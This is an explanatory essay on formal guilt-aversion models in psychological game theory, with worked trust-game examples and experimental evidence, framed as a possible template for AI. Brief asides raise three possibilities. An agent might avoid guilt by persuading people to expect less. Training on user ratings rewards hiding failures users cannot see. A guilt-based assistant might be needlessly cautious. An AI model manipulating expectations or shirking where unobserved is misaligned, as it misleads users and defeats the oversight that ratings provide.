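# Guilt aversion: the formal models, the evidence, and their use as a template for AI that responds to human expectations

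## What guilt aversion is and why it needs beliefs in the utility function

Guilt aversion is the willingness to give something up to avoid leaving another person with less than that person expected. Behavioural economists use the idea to explain why people repay trust, keep promises or give money to strangers when nothing compels them to. They write it as a term in a utility function, the formula that ranks outcomes for a person. Unusually, this term depends on a belief about what somebody else expected to get. Standard game theory doesn't allow utility to depend on beliefs in this way, so economists developed an extension, psychological game theory, that does.

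A taxi ride shows the need for it. A traveller lands in a foreign country, takes a cab from the airport and gives the driver exactly the tip that she believes he expects, because she would feel guilty if she gave less. The economists Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2020), in *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory*, turn this into a small model. The traveller has M dollars in her wallet and chooses a tip t, so she ends up with M − t and the driver with t. The driver makes no decision, and the two will never meet again. Her utility is

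(M − t) − θ × max(τ − t, 0)

where τ is the tip that the driver expects and θ is her guilt sensitivity, the number that says how much money she will give up to avoid one dollar of shortfall. Suppose that she carries $30 and that θ is 2.

| Tip | Traveller's money | Driver's money | Her utility if he expects $5 | Her utility if he expects $8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $30 | $0 | 20 | 14 |
| $5 | $25 | $5 | **25** | 19 |
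| $8 | $22 | $8 | 22 | **22** |
| $10 | $20 | $10 | 20 | 20 |

Her best tip moves from $5 to $8 although the dollar amounts in the table do not change. Each dollar she holds back below the driver's expectation saves her one dollar but adds guilt equivalent to losing two, and each dollar she tips above it costs her a dollar without reducing her guilt. She therefore matches the expectation if θ is above 1 and tips nothing if it is below 1. With θ above 1, even a driver who unreasonably expected all $30 would get it, which Battigalli and Dufwenberg concede could be unrealistic.

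### Why money alone cannot explain the tip

Battigalli and Dufwenberg use *payoff* to mean the material result, typically money, and *utility* to mean what a player tries to maximize. The traveller's payoff from a $5 tip is $25 in both cities, but her utility is 25 in one and 19 in the other.

Economists have long modeled motives other than greed. An altruist's utility rises with the driver's income, and someone who dislikes inequality loses utility as the gap between their income and the driver's widens. Either motive can produce a tip, but both depend only on how much money each person ends up with. An altruist whose best tip is $5 in one country will therefore also tip $5 in the next, whatever drivers there expect. For the tip to depend on what the driver expects, the utility function must include that expectation. Economists call such preferences belief-dependent because they change with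 what someone believes, even when the material outcomes stay the same.

In ordinary game theory, beliefs matter because they help a player predict what an action will achieve. A goalkeeper, for example, dives left because he believes the striker will shoot left. The traveller already knows exactly who will hold how much money after each possible tip, but the driver's belief still changes which tip she prefers.

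A standard model could explain the taxi ride without putting beliefs in the utility function, by treating the local tipping custom as a fixed fact about each city. This no longer works when the person who holds the expectation also has a decision to make, because the expectation then depends on how the players reason about each other. In *Dynamic psychological games*, Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2009) treat a player's ability or taste as a fixed input to the analysis, even if other players are unsure of it, whereas the analysis has to explain beliefs about what players will do.

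### Beliefs about beliefs

Their example is a trust game. Ann, the truster, can keep $1 or trust Bob, the trustee. If she trusts him, he can share, which leaves each of them with $2, or grab, which leaves him with $4 and her with nothing.

A strategy is a complete plan for the game, so "share if Ann trusts me" is a strategy of Bob's even if Ann never gives him the chance to carry it out. Ann's first-order belief, α, is the probability she assigns to this plan. If she trusts Bob, she expects 2α dollars, so he lets her down by that amount if he grabs. Bob cannot see α, so he has to rely on a second-order belief, β, which is his estimate of α. With a guilt sensitivity of 2.5, grabbing is worth 4 − 5β to him and sharing is worth 2, so he shares if β is above 0.4.

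An equilibrium is a combination of strategies and beliefs in which every player does the best they can given their beliefs, and all beliefs, including beliefs about other players' beliefs, are correct. In one equilibrium, Ann trusts, Bob shares, and both expect this. In another, Ann expects Bob to grab, so she keeps her dollar. Bob knows that she expects nothing from him, so he would feel no guilt about grabbing and would do it if she gave him the chance. The rules, the payoffs and Bob's sensitivity to guilt are the same in both equilibria, but the players' expectations differ and are self-fulfilling in each.

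Other belief-dependent motives can have the opposite effect. Reciprocity, the wish to repay kindness with kindness, makes Bob *less* inclined to share if he thinks Ann was confident that he would. If she was confident, she was looking after her own interests when she trusted him, so he has less of a favour to repay. To tell guilt from reciprocity, an experimenter therefore has to know what the players believed as well as what they did.

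Much of the evidence on guilt aversion comes from trust games and dictator games. In a dictator game, one person decides how to divide money with a passive recipient. The taxi ride has this form. The driver does nothing that would show the traveller what he expects, so she has to guess from what she knows of drivers in general. Bob can also use Ann's choice to trust him as evidence of what she expects.

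### From a theory of guilt to a theory of games

The psychology behind the models comes largely from Roy Baumeister, Arlene Stillwell and Todd Heatherton. They argued in 1994 that guilt is a social emotion, which people feel for hurting their partners and "for failing to live up to their expectations". They also argued that people change their behaviour to avoid guilt, and that this protects the relationship.

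Economists adopted only part of this. In the taxi model, a loss to the driver counts only if he did not expect it, so a traveller who gives nothing to a driver who expects no tip feels no guilt. The model also leaves out the relationship between the two people. *The Functions of Guilt* (Ent and Baumeister, 2016) describes a study in which Baumeister and his colleagues asked people to write about a time when they had made someone feel guilty or someone had made them feel guilty. It reports that 93% of the writers had a close relationship with the other person, and only one of more than 100 accounts described guilt towards a stranger. An airport taxi driver is a stranger, and so is the usual partner in an economics laboratory. The task probably biased the result, since people seldom get the chance to make a stranger feel guilty. Still, the result is a reason to expect the motive to be weaker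 in the laboratory than between people who are close.

The mathematics has a separate origin. In 1989 the economists John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti published the pioneering framework for psychological games. In an ordinary game, a player's utility depends only on how the game ends. In their framework, it also depends on the player's beliefs at the start of play about what others will do, what others believe, and so on without limit. This is enough to model the taxi ride, provided that the traveller's estimate of the driver's expectation stands in for the expectation itself, but it is not enough to model Bob's case.

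But Bob learns something during the game. If Ann is rational and cares only about money, she gives up a sure dollar only when 2α is at least 1, so α must be at least one half. Bob can work this out, so once Ann has trusted him, his β must also be at least one half, whatever it was before. Grabbing is then worth at most 1.5 to him, and he shares. Ann can work that out in turn, so she trusts him. Dufwenberg called this reasoning psychological forward induction. It reaches this outcome without assuming that the players start with correct beliefs, and it depends on Bob revising his belief during play. It also depends heavily on Bob's confidence that Ann is rational and cares only about money. If she might have trusted him out of kindness or by mistake, her choice is weaker evidence of what she expects.

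Battigalli and Dufwenberg's 2009 framework allows updated beliefs of this sort and also lets a player's utility depend directly on *other people's* beliefs. Bob does not know α, but people care about many facts they cannot observe, and they deal with them by weighing the possibilities. When Bob does this, the average value of 4 − 5α is 4 − 5β, so his choice is the same as before. This formulation is clearer because it separates what Bob cares about (Ann's disappointment) from what he believes about it.

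In the taxi example, this distinction changes how much the traveller tips. Suppose she thinks the driver is equally likely to expect $2 or $8. If her utility contains her average guess, she tips $5 for any θ above 1. If it contains the driver's actual expectation, she averages over the guilt she might feel, and tips $8 when θ is above 2 but $2 when θ is between 1 and 2. Saying that she tips what she believes he expects is therefore enough to determine her tip only if she is sure of her guess.

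*Guilt in Games* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2007) defines guilt for a wide class of games, using the framework from the 2009 article, which was then a working paper. It defines two versions of guilt. In simple guilt, an agent dislikes the let-down that it causes. In guilt from blame, an agent dislikes the other person's belief that it meant to let them down.

### A cost that people mostly avoid

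A traveller may tip a driver what he expects because she would feel guilty if she tipped less. Guilt then determines the size of the tip even though she never feels it. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2019), in *Psychological Game Theory*, an earlier version of their survey, count guilt among the motives that can matter most when the feeling does not occur. They add that economists find this obvious, whereas psychologists tend to study guilt when it does occur.

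In the taxi model, suppose two travellers each have $30 and a driver who expects a $5 tip. The first has a θ of 2, tips $5 and feels no guilt. The second has a θ of 0.5, tips nothing and feels guilt worth $2.50. A researcher who measured guilt after the ride would wrongly conclude that the second traveller was more conscientious.

Another reason not to read the guilt term as a feeling is that Bob may never find out what Ann expected. In some games a player never even learns how the game ended. Battigalli and Dufwenberg therefore state that their function does not represent utility the player experiences. They assume only that the player tries to maximize the function's expected value, given his or her beliefs.

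The psychological evidence fits this reading fairly well. Ent and Baumeister hold that anticipated guilt prevents bad behaviour, while felt guilt mainly teaches people what to avoid next time. In their own unpublished study, participants overestimated how guilty they would feel if they missed their personal goals. Anticipated and felt guilt are thus different quantities, and a model of choice needs the anticipated one. But if people learn to anticipate guilt by having felt it, then felt guilt still matters at an earlier stage, which the models leave out because they take θ as given.

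Researchers can estimate θ without asking anyone about emotions. *Psychopathic traits are related to diminished guilt aversion and reduced trustworthiness*, for example, fits a formula of this type to how much money trustees returned and how much they thought the truster expected back.

The model therefore describes a pattern of choice, which an artificial agent could show whether or not it feels anything. The agent would have to estimate what a person expects and give up some of its other goals to avoid falling short. The formula doesn't explain where a machine's θ would come from. People presumably acquire theirs through upbringing and past guilt, but a designer or a training process would have to supply a machine's.

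Two questions remain. The first is whether people's choices really follow what they think others expect, or whether the models merely fit behaviour that has some other cause. The second is whether developers should build an AI system on this pattern, or test existing systems for it. Answering the first doesn't settle the second, since a model that describes people poorly might still be a sensible specification for a machine, and an accurate one might describe something not worth copying. The taxi example gives one reason for caution. The traveller can avoid guilt by tipping the $5 that the driver expects, but she can also avoid it, and keep her $5, by persuading him to expect nothing.

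## Simple guilt: disliking the let-down one causes

The taxi formula covers one traveller, one driver and one decision. In *Guilt in Games*, Battigalli and Dufwenberg extend it to any finite game with money payoffs, however many players, moves and chance events the game contains. For an agent i who may disappoint another player j, their definition of simple guilt has four steps:

1. Before play starts, j has a plan for the game and a belief about what the other players and chance will do. Together these determine j's expected payoff, E.
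2. When the game ends, j receives a payoff m. The let-down, D, is max(E − m, 0), so a pleasant surprise counts as zero let-down and not as a negative amount.
3. Hold fixed what everyone else did and how chance turned out, and find the smallest let-down that i could have left j with by acting differently. Subtract this from D. The remainder, G, is the part of the let-down that i caused.
4. Agent i's utility is i's own payoff − θ × G, with one such guilt term for each other player.

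The sensitivity θ can differ between pairs of people, so an agent may mind disappointing a friend more than disappointing a stranger.

Step 3 matters when some disappointment is unavoidable. Suppose the traveller has only $3 left and the driver expects $5. If she tips all $3, he is still $2 short, but she could not have given more, so G is zero. If she tips nothing, the let-down is $5 and G is $3.

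Subtracting the unavoidable $2 does not change the prediction of what she does. The $2 is the same whatever she tips, so leaving it in lowers the utility of every tip by 2θ and does not change their order. This holds in any game, because the unavoidable part depends on other people's choices, chance and j's expectation, but not on what i does. Battigalli and Dufwenberg therefore use a shorter formula in their 2019 survey, own payoff − θ × D, which gives the same best choices. They used the longer one in 2007 because an agent cannot be guilty of what others did, and because they needed G to define guilt from blame.

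Under the longer formula, two people who cause the same harm can both have zero guilt. In one of the 2007 examples, either of two people can steal the only $2 a third person owns. If both steal, neither could have saved her money by abstaining, so G is zero for both. Under the shorter formula both have guilt, but neither can reduce it alone, so each still steals if he expects the other to.

Simple guilt depends only on the payoffs people expected and those they got. Battigalli, Corrao and Dufwenberg (2019), in *Incorporating belief-dependent motivation in games*, call such preferences game-independent because an economist can write them down before choosing the rules of the game. They compare the Ann and Bob game with a version in which Ann is a passive recipient and Bob either takes the $4 or shares it equally. In both games, Bob shares only if θ times β is at least 1, where β is his estimate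 of Ann's confidence in him.

For the trust game, this assumes that Bob is sure Ann meant to trust him, because her own plan is part of what she expected. If she had planned to keep her dollar and trusted him by mistake, she expected $1, so he lets her down by $1 if he takes everything, however likely she thought he was to share. The 2009 article by Battigalli and Dufwenberg includes a case in which Ann can destroy the surplus after Bob has shared it. If she planned to do that, she expected nothing, so Bob cannot let her down even if she was certain that he would share.

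### A trust game with hidden effort

*Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) applies the idea to a partnership in which the truster cannot see how hard the trustee works. The truster decides whether to enter the partnership. If she does, the trustee decides whether to perform or shirk.

| What happens | Truster gets | Trustee gets |
|---|---|---|
| Truster stays out | $5 | $5 |
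| Truster enters, trustee shirks | $0 | $14 |
| Truster enters, trustee performs | $12 with probability 5/6, otherwise $0 (average $10) | $10 |

The trustee earns a wage of $14 whether or not he makes an effort, and effort costs him $4. A die decides whether his effort succeeds, so a truster who gets nothing cannot tell whether he shirked or was unlucky. Charness and Dufwenberg simplify the guilt calculation by using the truster's average payoff when he makes the effort, which is $10.

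If both players care only about money, the trustee shirks. The truster foresees this and stays out, and each ends up with $5 when they could have had $10 on average.

Now give the trustee simple guilt. Let τ be the probability, in the truster's mind, that he will perform if she enters. (In the taxi example τ was a sum of money.) A truster who enters expects 10τ dollars, and shirking leaves her with nothing, so it lets her down by the whole 10τ. Like Bob, the trustee has to go by his estimate of τ. Shirking is worth 14 − 10θτ to him and performing is worth 10, so he performs if

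14 − 10θτ < 10, that is, if θ > 0.4/τ.

| τ | What the truster expects | θ must exceed | Value of shirking if θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $2 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.5 | $5 | 0.8 | 9 |
| 0.9 | $9 | 0.44 | 5 |

A trustee with a θ of 1 shirks if he thinks the truster has little faith in him, since shirking is then worth 12 to him and performing is worth 10. He performs in the other two rows. A trustee with a θ below 0.4 shirks even if the truster is certain he will perform.

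As with Ann and Bob, the truster's belief can be self-fulfilling. A trustee with a θ of 1 performs if he knows she is confident he will, and would shirk if he knows she is sure he will shirk. There is also an equilibrium between these two, which Battigalli and Dufwenberg call "insufficient trust" in Ann and Bob's game. Here, the truster assigns a probability of 0.4 to performance. The trustee is then indifferent between performing and shirking, so her belief is consistent with his incentives. She stays out because trusting him has an expected payoff of $4, less than the sure $5 she gets by staying out.

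Talk can move the players from one equilibrium to another. If the trustee promises to perform and thinks the truster believes him, his estimate of τ rises and shirking becomes less attractive to him, which gives her a good reason to believe the promise. With purely selfish players, the promise would change nothing because it doesn't affect the payoffs. Charness and Dufwenberg found that trustees who thought the truster expected more did perform more often, but this correlation has several possible explanations.

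### What the act of trusting reveals

Psychological forward induction, by which Bob inferred Ann's expectations from the dollar she gave up, works in the partnership game too:

1. A truster who cares only about money gives up a sure $5 only if 10τ is at least 5. Her decision to enter therefore reveals that τ is at least 0.5.
2. At a τ of 0.5, the trustee performs if his θ is above 0.8. A higher τ only strengthens his reason to perform.
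3. If the truster knows that his θ is above 0.8 and that he will reason in this way, she is certain that he will perform, so she enters.

For such a trustee, only the trusting equilibrium remains. The argument fails if θ is between 0.4 and 0.8. For example, a trustee with a θ of 0.5 performs only if τ is above 0.8, but he can infer from her entry only that τ is at least 0.5. He might still perform, but only if he has another reason to think she is that confident.

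Entering is stronger evidence of high expectations when a player gives up more money to do it. Charness and Dufwenberg also ran a version of the game in which staying out pays each player $7. Entering then reveals a τ of at least 0.7, so a θ just above 0.57 is enough.

Battigalli and Dufwenberg use a more elaborate trust game to show that a wider choice of investments can help too. Ann can split $2 equally with Bob, or she can invest it in one of several projects and let Bob share or grab the proceeds. Suppose there are two projects, worth $3 and $4, and Bob's θ is 1.6. He shares a project's proceeds if θ multiplied by his estimate of how confident she is that he will share them is above 1.

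If the $4 project were the only one, this would be the original game, in which Ann's trust reveals a confidence of at least 1/2. Bob might then grab, since 1.6 × 1/2 is only 0.8. The $3 project gives Ann only $1.50 if Bob shares, so she would choose it only with a confidence of at least 2/3. Since 1.6 × 2/3 is above 1, Bob would share, and Ann can count on $1.50 from that project. She would therefore pick the $4 project, which gives her at most $2, only if she expected at least $1.50 from it. That choice reveals a confidence of at least 3/4, so Bob would share, and Ann picks the $4 project. She never uses the $3 project, but having it available lets Bob infer more from her choice of the $4 one. With L evenly spaced projects, the argument works for any θ above 1 + 1/L.

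Bob still has to be confident that Ann is rational and selfish, and Ann has to know his θ. *Incomplete Information Models of Guilt Aversion in the Trust Game* (Attanasi, Battigalli and Manzoni, 2015) calls common knowledge of such preferences "farfetched", particularly in experiments that pair strangers at random. Its leading example keeps the payoffs of the original Ann and Bob game. Everyone knows that Ann is selfish, but only Bob knows whether his θ is below 1 or above 2. If it is below 1, he always grabs, because his guilt can never outweigh the $2 he gains. If it is above 2, he shares once Ann has trusted him, by the forward-induction argument. Ann should therefore trust him if she thinks a high θ is at least as likely as a low one. Bob can still infer something from her trust, but she is no longer certain that he will share.

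How common guilt aversion becomes may also depend on how visible it is. *On the Transmission of Guilt Aversion and the Evolution of Trust* (Della Lena, Manzoni and Panebianco, 2021) models a society in which parents pass the trait on to their children. The model predicts that the share of highly guilt-averse people never falls where people can observe the trait in one another, as in small communities.

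Woods and Servátka (2016), in *Testing Psychological Forward Induction and the Updating of Beliefs in the Lost Wallet Game*, examined whether people in New Zealand draw the inference that forward induction requires. In their game, a first mover either keeps $7 or gives it up, and if she gives it up, a second mover divides $20 between the two of them. Before the second movers decided, the experimenters asked them what first movers expected to get back. Some second movers already knew what their partner had done, and they considered only first movers who had made the same choice.

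| What the second mover knew | Number of people | Average estimate of what first movers expected |
|---|---|---|
| Partner gave up the $7 | 21 | $8.50 |
| Nothing | 17 | $6.06 |
| Partner kept the $7 | 15 | $4.19 |

The gap between the top two rows is statistically significant, but the gap between the bottom two is not. Of the 21 people whose partner had given up the money, 19 put the expectation at $7 or more, as the theory predicts. The first movers fit the theory less well. Nearly all of those who gave up the $7 expected at least that much back, but so did 14 of the 21 who kept it. Eight of these 14 expected exactly $7, so they had nothing to gain by giving it up, and the other six may have disliked the risk.

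The theory also implies that guilt-averse second movers return more when the first mover has given up more, but the evidence is against this. In an experiment published in 2000, Dufwenberg and Uri Gneezy varied the forgone sum from 4 to 16 and found no relation between it and the amount returned. A later experiment that made the sacrifice harder to overlook also found none. Woods and Servátka argue that a failure to update beliefs cannot explain the lack of a relation, since their second movers did update, and they consider this some evidence against guilt aversion.

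That conclusion goes a little beyond their data. They showed that people infer something from an act of trust, but because they used a single forgone sum, they could not show that people infer more from a larger sacrifice. In the 2000 experiment, second movers' guesses about what was expected did not rise with the forgone sum, and a guilt-averse person whose guess stays the same returns the same amount. The fixed $20 may also have drawn people towards an equal split, as Woods and Servátka recognise, and 8 of their 21 informed second movers returned exactly $10.

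### Which outcomes guilt can support

Guilt makes the efficient outcome possible in the partnership game, and Battigalli and Dufwenberg prove a more general result for games without chance moves. If every other ending would give at least one player less money than a particular ending does, and all players are sufficiently sensitive to guilt towards one another, the game has an equilibrium that reaches that particular ending for certain.

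If everyone expects the chosen ending, anyone who steers the game elsewhere leaves some player with less than he or she expected. A player who gains nothing from this has no reason to do it. A player who does gain compares the gain with θ times the other's loss, so no one has reason to deviate if θ exceeds the largest ratio of gain to loss that the game allows. In the partnership game, with the die replaced by its average, a trustee who shirks when the truster is certain of $10 gains $4 and costs her $10. The ratio is therefore 0.4, the same as the earlier threshold with τ set to 1.

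The theorem's condition doesn't require a fair ending. It also holds when the truster enters and the trustee shirks, because every other ending gives the trustee less than $14. If both players expect that ending, the trustee feels no guilt about shirking, since the truster expects nothing. The truster would gain $5 by staying out, but would leave the trustee $9 short of what he expected. If her θ is above 5/9, she enters and lets him take all $14. The usual analysis of the trust game misses this possibility because it gives guilt only to the trustee. The same problem arises with the driver who expects all $30 in the traveller's wallet.

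Under the theorem, guilt-averse players have at least one equilibrium with a good outcome, but they may not reach it. Battigalli and Dufwenberg show that if the players move simultaneously and there is no chance, every equilibrium of the selfish game in which players do not randomize remains an equilibrium, however high θ is. For example, suppose two colleagues each expect the other to contribute nothing to a joint project. Each would lose more than they gain by contributing, and neither would disappoint the other by holding back, so guilt aversion does not lead either of them to contribute.

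Guilt can break a selfish equilibrium when players move in turn. In one of the 2007 examples, Bob expects $2 because he thinks Ann will end the game at her first move. If both continue instead, Ann can then grab or share. A selfish Ann would grab, so a selfish Bob would not continue. But grabbing would leave Bob $2 below what he expected at the start, and if θ is above 1.5, Ann prefers to share. Bob can foresee this, so he continues if she does. Ann then no longer wants to end the game at her first move.

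### When chance is involved

The efficiency result applies only to games without chance moves, and Battigalli and Dufwenberg use a small example to show why. Ann chooses between a safe act and a risky one. Her payoff is the same either way, and Bob has no decision to make. The safe act gives Bob $5, while the risky act gives him $0 or $12 with equal odds, an average of $6. Suppose Bob expects Ann to choose the risky act, so his expected payoff is $6.

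| | Bad luck | Good luck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's payoff from the risky act | $0 | $12 | $6 |
| His let-down | $6 | $0 | $3 |
| Bob's payoff from the safe act | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| His let-down | $1 | $1 | $1 |

The expected let-down is $3 from the risky act and $1 from the safe one, so Ann plays safe if she has any guilt sensitivity. (The table uses the shorter formula. Subtracting the unavoidable let-down gives $2.50 and $0.50, which leaves the gap at $2.) The risky act therefore cannot be an equilibrium, although it is better for Bob on average and costs Ann nothing. The safe act can be an equilibrium because if Bob expects it, he expects $5 and gets it, whereas a gamble would let him down by $5 half the time.

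Ann makes the wrong choice because the formula counts only shortfalls. With good luck Bob would get $6 more than he expected, but in the formula this doesn't offset the $6 shortfall he would have with bad luck. An altruist who cared about Bob's average income would take the risk.

The bias can be large. Suppose the lucky payoff rises to $18, so that the risky act is worth $9 on average and Bob expects $9. The expected let-down is $4.50 from the risky act and $4 from the safe one, so Ann still chooses the sure $5. The lucky payoff has to exceed $20, making the average payoff more than twice the safe amount, before Ann takes the risk Bob expects her to take. Her caution would be reasonable if Bob disliked risk that much, but the formula doesn't include his attitude to risk. An AI assistant built on it would be just as cautious with a user who was happy to gamble.

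The die in Charness and Dufwenberg's game has a milder effect of the same kind. Their calculation treats performance as a sure $10 for the truster, but one time in six the die fails and she gets nothing even if the trustee performs. If the die is treated as a chance move, performing prevents on average only five sixths of the let-down that shirking would cause. The threshold for θ then rises from 0.4/τ to 0.48/τ, so when τ is 0.5, the trustee performs only if his θ is above 0.96.

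In the example with the safe and risky acts, Ann's choice also depends on how much Bob expects. Suppose he mistakenly expects $12. No outcome can exceed that, so each extra dollar he receives reduces the let-down by a dollar, and Ann does best by choosing the risky act, which gives him more on average. She switches from the safe act to the risky one only once Bob expects more than $10, which is more than either act gives him on average.

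## Guilt from blame: disliking being held responsible

Under simple guilt, a trustee who shirks pays the same psychological cost whether or not the truster can ever find out. He may care more about what she will think of him. Battigalli and Dufwenberg capture this in their other model, guilt from blame, which replaces the let-down an agent causes with the let-down that the other person thinks the agent meant to cause. For an agent i and another player j, the definition has three steps:

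1. Before play starts, i has a plan and an estimate of what j expects. Together these determine how much let-down i expects to cause j, on average, beyond what i could not have prevented. Call this amount G⁰.
2. When the game ends, j knows his or her own payoff and perhaps more about what happened. From this, j estimates G⁰. The estimate is B, the blame that j places on i.
3. Agent i's utility is i's own payoff − θ × B, with one such term for each other player.

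Under guilt from blame, an agent who deliberately harms someone feels no guilt if the victim puts the harm down to bad luck, but an agent who did nothing wrong feels guilty if the victim suspects the harm was deliberate.

Guilt from blame requires more layers of belief than simple guilt does. Suppose Bob is the trustee. Ann has an expectation, and Bob has an estimate of it. Ann's blame is her belief about how far Bob, given that estimate, meant to disappoint her. Bob cannot observe her blame either, and his estimate of it is a fourth-order belief. In their later survey, Battigalli and Dufwenberg call guilt from blame the main exception to the rule that a utility function has to contain only first-order beliefs, whether the player's own or other people's.

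### What people learn after the last move

Economists usually don't specify what players learn after a game ends. In standard game theory, that information can't affect anyone's choice, because utility depends only on the outcome and no decisions remain. Under guilt from blame, the trustee's utility also depends on what the truster believes after the game, so he behaves differently if he knows that she will see what he did.

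The partnership game with hidden effort is a good example. A truster who gets nothing has met either a shirker or a trustee whose die failed. If she thought beforehand that he would perform with probability τ, the probability that he shirked, given that she got nothing, is

s = (1 − τ) / (1 − τ + τ/6).

*Moral Emotions and Partnership* (Bracht and Regner, 2011) uses this probability to predict what the trustee does. Shirking always leaves her with nothing, so it lowers his utility by θ × 10τ × s. Performing leaves her with nothing one time in six, so it lowers his expected utility by a sixth of that. If she can see his choice, shirking lowers his utility by the full θ × 10τ and performing does not lower it at all. The table gives the value of each act to a trustee with a θ of 1 who knows τ.

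| τ | s | Shirking, choice hidden | Performing, choice hidden | Shirking, choice visible | Performing, choice visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.86 | **9.7** | 9.3 | 9 | **10** |
| 0.7 | 0.72 | 9.0 | **9.2** | 7 | **10** |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | **10.4** | 9.4 | 5 | **10** |
| 1 | 0 | **14** | 10 | 4 | **10** |

When his choice is visible, this trustee performs whenever τ is above 0.4, as he would under simple guilt, but when it is hidden, he performs only if τ is between 0.6 and 0.8. Below that range, she expects too little to be very disappointed, and above it, she trusts him so much that she blames a bad result on the die. If she is certain that he will perform, he can shirk "with impunity", as Battigalli and Dufwenberg put it, however high his θ is. The hidden version therefore has no equilibrium in which she is certain he will perform and he does. Training an AI system on user ratings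 creates a similar incentive, since users can mark down only the failures they notice.

Experiments on lying show how much this kind of information can matter. In a 2013 study by Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi, people rolled a die in private and earned the number they reported, except that a six earned nothing. If everyone had been honest, each number would have made up about 17% of the reports, and if everyone had been selfish, all the reports would have been fives. Instead, 35% of people reported a five and 25% a four.

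Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg explained this in 2018 by assuming that people dislike the amount of cheating an audience suspects them of. If the audience expected honesty, a five would arouse no suspicion, so everyone would report a five. If it expected everyone to report a five, someone who cared enough could avoid suspicion by reporting the number that earned nothing. When people are sensitive enough to suspicion, the only equilibria left involve partial lying. If the audience can also see the roll, the theory predicts that each person either tells the truth or reports a five. Uri Gneezy, Agne Kajackaite and Joel Sobel ran a version in which an observer knew the roll, and Battigalli and Dufwenberg report that behaviour moved in that direction. The audience has no money at stake in these studies, so the motive isn't guilt from blame, but like guilt from blame it depends on what someone else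 learns at the end.

### A theft with two suspects

Blame also weakens when the victim cannot tell which of several people harmed her. In the earlier theft example from Battigalli and Dufwenberg, Ann and Bob are the two people who can steal Cleo's $2. They decide simultaneously, and a lone thief gets the full $2. Cleo sees only how much money she has left. Suppose Ann and Bob each have a θ of 1.5 towards her, and that she expects neither to steal.

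Under simple guilt, a lone thief gains 2 but suffers guilt of 1.5 × 2 = 3. Neither wants to steal if the other abstains, so both abstaining is an equilibrium.

Under guilt from blame, a thief's guilt depends on how strongly Cleo suspects him or her. She was sure that nobody would steal, so she has to explain a theft she did not expect. The equilibrium concept treats unexpected acts as very rare mistakes, which makes two thefts at once infinitely less likely than one. Her suspicions of Ann and Bob therefore add up to 100%, and at least one of them gets no more than half. That person suffers at most 1.5 × 2 × ½ = 1.5 by stealing and gains 2, so he or she steals. Concentrating the suspicion on one person does not prevent theft, because if Cleo would be sure that Bob did it, Ann could steal without feeling guilt, and Bob would suffer the blame for her theft.

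Both abstain in equilibrium only if θ is at least 2, compared with 1 under simple guilt. The gap widens with the number of suspects. If ten people could each take the money, at least one of them would draw no more than a tenth of the suspicion, so θ would have to be at least 10 for all of them to abstain. That person would still steal even if they would pay $9 to avoid $1 of certain blame. Under simple guilt the threshold stays at 1, because a lone thief knows they caused the loss.

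### Doing what the other person expects

An agent who fears blame may also stick to what someone expects when another act would let that person down less. In another of the 2007 examples, Ann learns whether luck is good or bad, which are equally likely, and then decides whether a gamble on Bob's behalf goes ahead. Her own payoff is the same whatever she does.

| | Bad luck | Good luck |
|---|---|---|
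| Bob's payoff if the gamble goes ahead | $0 | $8 |
| Bob's payoff if Ann cancels it | $2 | $2 |

Suppose Bob expects Ann to go ahead every time, so he expects $4 on average. If Ann felt simple guilt, she would cancel when luck is bad, because cancelling gives Bob $2 and lets him down by $2, while going ahead gives him $0 and lets him down by $4. Going ahead every time is therefore not an equilibrium.

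Under guilt from blame, Ann may let Bob end up with nothing because rescuing him from bad luck could make him blame her more. If Bob gets $0 or $8, he concludes that Ann followed the plan he expected. That plan lets him down by $2 on average and the best plan by $1, so he blames her for the extra $1. If he gets $2, he knows that she departed from the plan, but not how. He might guess that she cancels when luck is good and goes ahead when it is bad. That plan would let him down by $3 on average, $2 more than the best plan, so rescuing him would double the blame.

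This equilibrium depends on Bob's uncharitable guess. If he took the $2 to mean that Ann cancels only when luck is bad, he would not blame her, and she would cancel. The equilibrium concept allows either guess, because Bob never expected to get $2 and has no experience to check his guess against.

### When the two models agree

Battigalli and Dufwenberg prove that simple guilt and guilt from blame have the same equilibria, for any values of θ, in two-player games with simultaneous moves and no chance moves, provided neither player randomizes. If Bob gets less than he expected in such a game, he can blame only Ann. She expected him to play his part in the equilibrium, so she foresaw exactly how much her departure from it would reduce his payoff. She therefore lets him down by as much as she meant to, which is also as much as he thinks she meant to.

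The two models can also differ without a third player or chance, when players move in turn. In the earlier game, Bob expects $2 because he thinks Ann will end the game at her first move. Suppose that if she continues, Bob can end the game and take $1, and that he plans to. If Ann continues, he concludes that she expected him to do this and so meant to cost him $1. Blame depends on what she expected at the start, so nothing she does later can change it. If Bob unexpectedly continues too, sharing with him would not reduce the blame, so Ann grabs. The selfish equilibrium therefore survives under guilt from blame, although simple guilt breaks it.

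Battigalli and Dufwenberg prove that simple guilt can support efficient outcomes. They conjecture that the same holds for guilt from blame, but they can prove it only if every player can identify, at the end, who departed from the expected course of play. The theft example shows why this condition might matter.

### Experiments on exposure

An experimenter can separate the two motives by varying whether the harmed person learns what the trustee chose. If the harmed person will learn this, shirking becomes less attractive under guilt from blame. Under simple guilt it should make no difference, provided that expectations stay the same. But trusters may expect more from a trustee whose choice they will see, in which case simple guilt also predicts more cooperation.

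Bracht and Regner ran such a test with 384 students in Jena, using the partnership game with hidden effort. Half the trustees knew the truster would learn only her own payoff, and the other half knew she would also learn their choice. Beforehand, some trustees could send no message, some had to complete a set sentence about their intentions, and some could write freely. In half the sessions everyone played both roles, which gave a total of 288 trustee decisions.

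| Message | Performed, choice hidden | Performed, choice visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 of 48 (33%) | 20 of 48 (42%) |
| Set sentence | 27 of 48 (56%) | 33 of 48 (69%) |
| Free text | 27 of 48 (56%) | 31 of 48 (65%) |
| All | 70 of 144 (49%) | 84 of 144 (58%) |

Exposure raised cooperation by about 10 percentage points. In a regression that controls for the trustees' second-order beliefs, their promises and several personal characteristics, the effect is about 9 points and is significant at the 1% level. The raw totals are weaker evidence, since a standard test comparing 70 with 84 gives a p-value of about 0.10.

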